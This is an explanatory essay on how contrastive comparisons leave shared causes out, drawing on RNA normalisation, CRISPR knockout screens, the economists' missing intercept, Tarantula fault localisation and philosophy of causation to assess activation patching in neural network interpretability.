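To compare gene activity in two kinds of cell, biologists measure RNA, the copies that cells make of their active genes. They usually take the same total amount of RNA from each sample, or divide each gene's reading by the total. This removes accidental differences, such as one tube containing more material than another, but also any real difference in how much RNA a cell contains. According to *20 years of stemness*, most studies before 2012 assumed that all cells contain about the same amount.

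Take a cell with only three active genes, and double the activity of each:

| Gene | Copies per cell before | Copies per cell after | Share before | Share after | Normalised change | Change against an external standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 30% | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 120 | 60% | 60% | 1 | 2 |

Every gene's RNA has doubled, but its share of the total is the same, so its normalised change is 1. A researcher can recover the increase by adding a known amount of foreign RNA for each cell, called a spike-in. With 10 spike-in copies per cell, the ratio of gene A to the spike-in rises from 10/10 to 20/10. Even if the machine reports only shares of the new totals, 110 and 210, dividing gene A's share by the spike-in's share cancels the total, so the measured change is 2.

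Normalisation can also produce false changes. If the activity of genes B and C doubles while A stays at 10, the total rises from 100 to 190 and A's share falls from 10 to 5.3 percent. A then appears to have lost almost half its activity, while B and C appear to have gained only about 5 percent.

Biologists noticed the problem while studying Myc, a gene that is overactive in many cancers. Two studies in 2012 found that high levels of Myc increased gene activity generally instead of switching on a particular set of genes. In *Revisiting Global Gene Expression Analysis* (2012), Lovén, Orlando and colleagues added a standard to their samples according to the number of cells. *The Influence of the Global Gene Expression Shift on Downstream Analyses* describes a general rise of about two to three times in their samples with high Myc. The Scientist reported in *mRNA Not Equal in All Cells* that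 three common methods of measuring gene activity had hidden such differences.

Fardin, Moretti and colleagues (2007) had already used external standards in *Normalization of low-density microarray using external spike-in controls*, mixing eight bacterial RNAs with RNA from immune cells deprived of oxygen. They designed the experiment for cases where nobody knows what proportion of genes will change. But a standard reveals a rise in every gene only if the amount added depends on the number of cells. If a researcher first takes 100 units of RNA from each sample and then adds 10 units of standard, both samples show 10 units of gene A for 10 units of standard, so the measured change is again a factor of 1.

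This makes old data hard to correct. Bioprocess Online (2012) quotes Orlando as saying that public databases held over 750,000 expression datasets, generally without cell numbers, so it was unclear whether anyone could re-examine them. The amount of standard added also has to be accurate, since a sample that receives 10 percent too little will make every gene look 11 percent more active. Critics raised this concern about single-cell measurements, and Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA sequencing*, ran mixture experiments to measure how much the added amount varies. The older normalisation is still used.

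### Genes that every cell needs

Geneticists can find universal causes by removing them. In a CRISPR knockout screen, they disable a different gene in each of many cells. Each cell carries a short guide sequence that directs a cutting enzyme to the target gene and also serves as a label. If cells die or stop dividing without a certain gene, the guide for that gene becomes rare.

*Project Score database* scores a gene by comparing how common its guides are after 14 days with how common they were in the starting collection. If a guide falls from 400 per million to 100 per million, the change is log₂(100/400), or −2. If the same gene scores −2 in two cancer cell lines (populations of cancer cells grown in the laboratory), the difference between the lines is 0, although the cells in both lines need the gene. The comparison with the starting collection detects the gene because it doesn't use the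 other line.

Geneticists call genes that nearly all cells need core essential genes. *Measuring error rates in genomic perturbation screens* found that many of them are involved in basic work such as copying DNA and making proteins. *Essential genes* lists three early screens that counted 1,580 (Hart and colleagues), 1,734 and 1,878 of them, or around 8 to 10 percent of protein-coding genes. A later analysis of two larger projects found 942 in one and 650 in the other, with 519 in both. *CancerOmicsStudio (CoS)* found 143 genes that met a strict cut-off in all 1,186 cell lines.

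Cancer researchers who remove genes find so many of these core genes that they often have to discard them to see anything else. In *Genome-wide CRISPR screens of oral squamous cell carcinoma reveal fitness genes*, more than 80 percent of the genes the cancer cells needed were already on lists of core genes. The researchers excluded them because a drug against such a gene would probably harm healthy cells too. Vinceti, Karakoc and colleagues (2021) wrote the *CoRe* software to separate core genes from the rest, and they also cite drug safety as a reason.

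Disabling one gene at a time can still miss a universally essential function if two genes can each perform it. *Measuring error rates in genomic perturbation screens* notes that core essential genes are less likely than other genes to have a close relative elsewhere in the genome. One likely reason is that a relative can take over when a gene fails, much as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

### The missing intercept

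Economists can rarely run an experiment on a whole country, so they compare regions or households within it. If a government spends more in some regions than in others, they can test whether output rises more where spending is higher. They usually include a separate constant for each year, called a time fixed effect, which absorbs the effects of national events such as recessions. But it also absorbs any effect the spending has on every region equally.

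The lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* set out the problem in one equation:

output in region i = α + β × spending in region i + γ × average spending + other influences

Here β is the effect of spending on the region that receives it, and γ is the effect on all regions of the average amount spent. The value of γ may be positive if people in one region spend their extra income on goods from others, or negative if workers leave other regions for a booming one. Raising spending by 1 everywhere raises average output by β + γ. Within any year, γ × average spending is the same for every region, so comparing regions recovers only β. Economists call the lost part the missing intercept because the comparison gives the slope of a line but not its height.

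Two regions are enough to show how much this can matter. Both start with an output of 100, and the government then spends 10 in region B and nothing in region A, an average of 5. Let β be 1:

| γ | Output in A | Output in B | Difference between regions | Rise in average output | True effect per unit of average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102.5 | 112.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
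| −1 | 95 | 105 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The regional comparison gives an effect of 10/10 = 1 in every row. In the last row, the spending only moved output from A to B.

According to the slides, this affects a well-known estimate that import competition explains a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment. The estimate comes from scaling up a regional result to the whole country, which is valid only under strong assumptions.

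In *The Missing Intercept*, Wolf (2023) tries to recover the lost part of the effect of the US government's 2008 payments to households. Earlier comparisons between households suggested that recipients spent about 50 cents of each dollar in the quarter they received it and 20 cents in the next. These figures leave out changes in prices and in demand for workers, which affect everyone.

Wolf fills the gap with a model that gives conditions under which extra household spending affects the rest of the economy in the same way as extra government spending. Economists who estimate the effects of government spending from national data over time generally find that each extra dollar raises output by about one dollar. That leaves private spending roughly unchanged, so the missing intercept is close to zero. The household comparisons therefore give about the right answer for the country as a whole.

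The answer depends on the model's assumptions, including that households and the government buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate. The two kinds of spending must also follow a similar path over time, with similar financing and a similar response from the central bank. Wolf simulated economies that break the model's assumptions, found that most violations make the method overstate the total effect, and therefore recommends treating the result as an upper bound.

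The choice of units also changes which effects a comparison misses. Suppose extra spending raises wages throughout a town. Comparing neighbours in that town misses the rise, but comparing the town with another one captures it. Wolf notes that regional estimates include such local effects, whereas household estimates don't.

In the missing intercept problem, unlike smoking in Rose's society, the cause varies between regions and only part of its effect is common to them. The closest counterpart in a network is a component that raises the logits of two answers equally, so its effect cancels in the logit difference.

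### The line that every test runs

Programmers can look for a faulty line of code by comparing tests that fail with tests that pass. A tool called Tarantula records which lines each test runs. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, give its score as:

suspiciousness = F / (P + F)

where F is the share of failing tests that run the line and P is the share of passing tests that run it. With 10 failing and 90 passing tests, the scores could be:

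| Failing tests that run the line | Passing tests that run the line | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 / (0.1 + 1) | 0.91 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.5 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 0 | 45 | 0 / (0.5 + 0) | 0 |

A line that every test runs scores exactly 0.5 whether or not it is faulty. Such a line can be faulty even though 90 tests pass. For example, it might give a variable the wrong starting value, which most tests overwrite before the program uses it. A score of 0.5 also doesn't identify the lines that every test runs, because a line run by half of the passing tests and half of the failing tests has the same score. To find the universal lines, a programmer would have to look at how many tests run each line.

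Tarantula's score is still an improvement on plain subtraction, which removes every line that a passing test also runs. Jones and Harrold use a short program that should return the middle of three numbers, with one failing and five passing tests. Subtraction leaves nothing, because one passing test runs exactly the same lines as the failing one. Tarantula gives the faulty line the highest score, 0.83.

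They also compared Tarantula with Cause Transitions, a method that closely resembles activation patching. It pauses a passing and a failing run, swaps part of the program's memory between them, and resumes to see whether the failure moves too. On a standard set of small faulty programs, Tarantula led to the fault within the first 10 percent of the code examined in 56 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for the basic version of Cause Transitions. If a bad value is the same in both runs at some point, neither method can single it out by comparing the runs there.

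Tarantula's developers had noticed the limit in an earlier test. In *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, Jones, Harrold and Stasko applied the tool, which colours suspicious lines red and safe ones green, to 20 faulty versions of a program with 6,218 executable lines. In two versions, the faulty lines came out orange or yellow, and the developers traced both faults to code that sets starting values, which all or most tests run. These versions had almost no red lines. Jones and colleagues suggest that a lack of red might itself indicate this kind of fault, but say they have too few examples to be sure.

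For such cases, they propose tracing the dependencies between lines. The programmer works backwards from the wrong output through the lines that affected it, much as information flow routes trace a prediction back through a network. If the wrong starting value reached the output, it will be on the path, however many other tests ran the same line.

A programmer can also check whether the line is faulty by replacing it with a correct one and seeing whether the failing tests pass. Deleting the line would only show whether the program needs it. If we delete the line that reads the three numbers, the program can't do its job, even though that line is correct.

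### Four kinds of repair

The repairs in these fields fall into four kinds, and each has a counterpart in networks:

| Repair | Example | Counterpart in a network | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wider range of conditions | Comparing populations that smoke different amounts | A new kind of prompt, or another model | Anything that stays constant across the wider range |
| An absolute standard | Foreign RNA added per cell | The activation itself, measured from a fixed point | Whether the output depends on the component |
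| Direct removal | Disabling a gene | Ablation | Components with backups, if removed one at a time |
| A model of the common effect | Using government spending to estimate the missing intercept | Calculating a contribution from the network's own equations | Effects that the calculation leaves out |

Tracing dependencies in code fits best with the last kind, since it relies on knowing how one line affects another.

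Researchers can create a wider range of conditions more easily in a network than in a population. Two countries differ in many ways at once, but a researcher can change one word of a prompt, or fine-tune a copy of a model and keep the original. This advantage shrinks when researchers compare models from separate training runs. The models' weights may differ everywhere, so attributing a difference in behaviour to one component is as risky as attributing a difference between countries to one habit.

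An absolute standard is less necessary in networks, because researchers can read activations directly. If an earlier study didn't record something, they can run the old model again, provided they still have its weights. They can still make the biologists' mistake if they discard the scale themselves, for instance by converting each component's activity into a share of its layer's total, because the shares would stay the same if every activation in the layer doubled. The analogy fails at zero, because zero has no fixed meaning for an activation, whereas a count of zero means that a cell has none of a gene's RNA.

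Direct removal carries over best to neural networks, which are much easier to experiment on than cells. A researcher can ablate a component, restore it and try another value on the same input, whereas the surviving cells can adapt during a 14-day knockout screen. But ablating a component requires choosing a replacement value, which geneticists don't have to do when they disable a gene.

In knockout screens, geneticists disable thousands of genes in many cell lines, score each gene separately in each line, and only then sort the genes into those that matter in every line and those that matter only in some. Researchers could study a network the same way, by ablating every component on many unrelated tasks and scoring each component on each task before comparing any scores.

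Economists need a model of the common effect because they can't run 2008 again without the payments. Researchers can usually run the equivalent experiment on a trained network. They can also read some common effects directly from the network's equations, such as the 3 units that b adds to the output in the small network. Studying the effects of training is more like the economists' situation. To learn how one batch of data affected everything a large model does, researchers would ideally train the model again without it, which may cost too much to do often.

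Models are easy to copy, but that doesn't solve the problem of backup components, because researchers still have to decide which components to remove together. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 possible pairs and 487,344 possible groups of three. Testing every pair is feasible in a model that small, but there are soon too many larger groups to test, so researchers have to start from a shorter list of candidates.

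## Is leaving shared components out a fault or the purpose of a contrast?

Leaving shared components out is the purpose of a contrast when a researcher wants to know why a model gave one answer rather than another. It becomes a fault when someone treats the result as a full account of how the model answers. Philosophers have had a similar argument about ordinary causes for almost two centuries.

### The spark and the oxygen

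Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, begins with a fire. Oxygen and a spark both caused it, but normally only the spark explains it.

Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) gives rules for finding causes. The method of difference compares a case where something happens with a case where it doesn't, when the two differ in only one respect. That respect is the cause, or an indispensable part of it. Activation patching between matched prompts works the same way. If the cases where something happens have only one other circumstance in common, the method of agreement identifies that circumstance as the cause. Looking for attention heads that appear in every route is a rough version of this second method, but two prompts share far more than one circumstance.

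A spark makes the difference between a room on fire and the same room not on fire, but it is only "an indispensable part" of the cause, in Mill's words, because the spark alone wouldn't burn anything. Cheng and Novick (1991) explain in *Causes versus enabling conditions* that Mill thought a set of conditions usually produces an event, and that each condition in the set is equally necessary. He called people's habit of picking one of them as the cause "capricious".

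Mackie (1974) thought the question being asked determines what counts as a cause and what counts as background. In his example, gas leaks into a flat, and the flat explodes when Jones strikes a match. Someone who asks for the cause wants to know what made this occasion different from others in the same building. People strike matches there all the time, so the leak is the cause and the match belongs to the background, which Mackie called the causal field. In a patching experiment, the causal field is whatever the two prompts have in common.

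Van Fraassen (1980) and Lipton (1990) build the comparison into the question, which becomes "Why this rather than that?" The event to explain is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. A standard example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a few of them. If Smith has paresis and Jones never had syphilis, then syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones also had syphilis, it no longer explains the difference, although it is just as much a cause of Smith's illness. Lipton's rule is that a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

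In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis distinguishes contrastive questions from plain ones. "Why did Smith get paresis?" is a plain question, and syphilis is a good answer to it.

### A score that should be undefined

Cheng and Novick turned the idea of a background into a formula for how people judge causes. For a factor i, they compute

contrast = share of cases with the effect when i is present − share of cases with the effect when i is absent

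over the cases that the question is about, which they call the focal set. Their example is a forest fire. With some invented figures for 1,000 days in one forest, the contrasts are:

| Factor | Fires when present | Fires when absent | Contrast in the forest | Contrast in other settings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 5 in 20 days | 2 in 980 days | 0.248 | Not needed | Cause |
| Oxygen | 7 in 1,000 days | No such days | Undefined | Positive | Enabling condition |
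| Stones | 7 in 1,000 days | No such days | Undefined | Zero | Irrelevant |

Comparing days in the forest can't distinguish oxygen from stones, because both are always there. The formula would have to divide by the number of days without them, which is zero, so it is undefined for both. Telling them apart requires another setting, such as a chamber without oxygen. Whether a factor counts as the cause can also depend on the setting. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré describe a factory that deliberately keeps oxygen out of a process. If oxygen gets in and a fire breaks out, it makes sense to call oxygen the cause.

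Activation patching gives a less clear result in the same situation. It gives a score of 0 both to a component that never varied and to one that varied without affecting the answer, so a reader can't tell whether the component was untested or was tested and found to do nothing. Researchers could easily fix this by reporting, with each score, how much the component's activation changed.

### In defence of matched prompts

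Heimersheim and Nanda recommend matched prompts for their precision, and because patching tends to keep the model closer to its normal states than ablation does.

Nanda's post *how to think about activation patching* makes the fuller case for leaving shared components out. A short sentence about Mary and John activates many mechanisms at once. Some presumably detect that the text is English or that a name should come next, and others track how common each word is, which favours "John" over "Mary" by a factor of two or three. A researcher who had to explain all of these together would make little progress. Matched prompts let the researcher study one mechanism without understanding the rest. Nanda calls this a "double-edged sword" because the result can show how the model picks the right name once it has identified the task, but not how it identifies the task.

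*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) argues that people also leave shared causes out of their explanations. If someone asks why a company hired a candidate rather than rejecting them, nobody answers that the candidate applied, because a rejected candidate would have applied too.

Jacovi and colleagues also show how much the foil can matter. They studied a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model tends to answer "implies" when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. They removed the information about this overlap and measured how far the model's preference for "implies" over each alternative fell, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible fall. It fell by 0.433 against "neither" but by only 0.006 against "contradicts". A researcher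 who used only "contradicts" as the foil would have concluded that overlap hardly matters.

Cheng and Novick give a practical reason to prefer differences. Knowing about lightning helps a ranger predict the next forest fire, while knowing about oxygen doesn't, because oxygen is always present in the forest. But this advantage holds only in settings where oxygen doesn't vary.

### When readers expect the whole mechanism

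Many readers want to know the mechanism, and some papers encourage them to treat a circuit as a description of it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability partly as a search for causal-mechanistic explanations, which identify the processes that produce a phenomenon. By that definition, an explanation of a fire should include oxygen, even though oxygen is also present when nothing burns.

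*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) claims that a circuit's faithfulness ensures "reliable explanations". *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, uses the usual faithfulness score to judge whether a circuit captures the target behaviour. In the small network y = g·s + b, the circuit with only s gets a perfect faithfulness score.

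On Lewis's view, explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, so the defenders can reply that a partial account is still an explanation. This seems right, but then the researcher has to say which part the account covers.

Ferrando and Voita object that patching results are "subjective" because they depend on a template that a person chose. This dependence isn't a flaw in itself, because changing the foil changes the question, and the overlap example shows how different two correct answers can be. The objection is stronger when a paper names the task but not the foil, because readers can't tell which contrast the circuit explains.

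*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares the conclusions of 7,561 defensible analyses of one model on one task. About 48 percent attribute the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44 percent to late layers. Two analyses picked at random disagree about the layers or the size of the circuit 73 percent of the time. Analyses that address different questions needn't contradict each other, but a report that says only "early layers" doesn't show which question its analysis addressed.

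### What the Merkel prompt takes for granted

Suppose a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The comparison can explain:

- how the model tells Merkel from Biden;
- where it retrieves "Germany" for one and "America" for the other;
- how the retrieved country reaches the last token.

It takes for granted:

- that the text is in English;
- that the sentence is about a political leader;
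- that the answer should be a country and not, say, a party;
- whatever the model needs on any text, such as a massive activation at a fixed marker before every prompt.

A component that moves the country to the last token belongs to the first list because, like a name mover head, it carries different content in the two runs, while a component that switches retrieval on equally in both runs belongs to the second.

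Other prompts would move some of these assumptions into the first list:

| Second prompt | Question | Still taken for granted |
|---|---|---|
| "Joe Biden is the leader of" | Why Germany rather than America? | The language, and that the answer is a country |
| The Merkel sentence in German | Why "Germany" rather than "Deutschland"? | Who Merkel is and what she leads |
| "Angela Merkel was born in the city of" | Why Germany rather than Hamburg? | The language and who Merkel is |

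Leaving out the component that favours countries is correct when the question is "Why Germany rather than America?", because that component supports both answers equally. But it may leave out a large part of the cause when the question is simply "Why does the model say Germany?"

Cheng and Novick's work suggests that plain questions usually imply a comparison too. "Gravity makes objects fall" implies that objects wouldn't fall in a chamber without gravity, even though it sounds like a claim about every object. By the same reasoning, a researcher who wants to know how the model answers at all needs to compare it with a case where it can't answer, which ablation can provide.

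### Claims that outrun a contrast

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out which claims different kinds of evidence license. For a contrast between matched prompts, four claims go too far:

| Claim | What the contrast licenses | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| This circuit is how the model does the task | With the rest of the network running, these components account for the difference between these prompts | Running the circuit while the rest takes values from varied inputs, and then zeros |
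| This component is irrelevant, because it scored zero | Swapping its activation between these prompts doesn't change this measure | Ablating it, or finding prompts on which it varies |
| The circuit works the same way on other prompts | The effect holds, on average, for the pairs tested | New prompts that vary what the original pairs kept fixed |
| Removing this component would do this much damage | Giving it its value from the other prompt did this much damage | Removing it, and stating the replacement value |

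**Completeness.** Joshi and colleagues say that circuit discovery shows the effect of one chosen ablation on the prompts tested, and doesn't yet identify a unique location for the behaviour. More tests may not help if they share the same background. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes strong evidence for a circuit as a combination of four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. In the small network, s alone can produce all four results. Patching or zeroing s accounts for the whole gap between the prompts, which gives the first two. A simple rule that outputs 1 for the Colosseum and 0 for the Louvre can replace s, and the effect carries over to other landmarks as long as g stays at 2 and b at 3. The four results are good evidence that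 s matters, but they don't rule out that other components matter too.

Swapping activations between the two prompts can't show that a shared component is irrelevant. A second network could have the same activations for g and b but not connect them to the output, which would be 2·s + 3, with the 2 and the 3 as fixed numbers. Every swap between the two prompts gives the same result in both networks, but zeroing b lowers the output by 3 in the original and has no effect in the second. Joshi and colleagues call hypotheses that the available evidence can't separate an equivalence class. They compare the situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet, because only one is magnetised.

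A high score can also be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch reproduced an output through components that were normally disconnected or dormant. According to the survey, a successful patch is evidence of a role in the mechanism only "within the tested setting".

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a stated population of tests, which includes the prompt pairs and the way the researcher chose the components. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise say that patching supports no statement about behaviour outside the prompts it used. Leaving out a constant component does not harm predictions within those prompts, but it can mislead on prompts where the component's value changes. On "The Colosseum is made of", a researcher who knew only about s would predict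 an output of 5, but g is 0 and the output is 3.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a more practical case: changing a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests. This shows that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Some researchers now prefer to judge interpretability by measurable results instead of understanding. Joshi and colleagues reply that researchers still need a reason to expect such results to hold in new conditions.

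*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) describes patching as a way to find which parts of a model have an effect "when removed", but its experiments replace activations with those from a counterfactual prompt. In these experiments, a circuit of all the attention heads in the last layer matched the full model's accuracy, and the paper concludes that the calculation relies mainly on the last layers. The experiments support a narrower claim, that the other heads needn't carry information specific to the prompt. Some of them might still supply a constant that the last layer needs.

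Swapping a component's value and removing it can have different effects even when the component varies between prompts. Suppose s were 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Louvre. Patching it would lower the output from 5 to 1, a loss of 4, but zeroing it would lower the output to 3, a loss of 2. Nanda's post describes a related problem. If the two prompts swap the names, the logit difference might be 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. Setting every logit to zero gives a difference of 0, which counts as 50 percent recovery even though the model now assigns every word the same probability.
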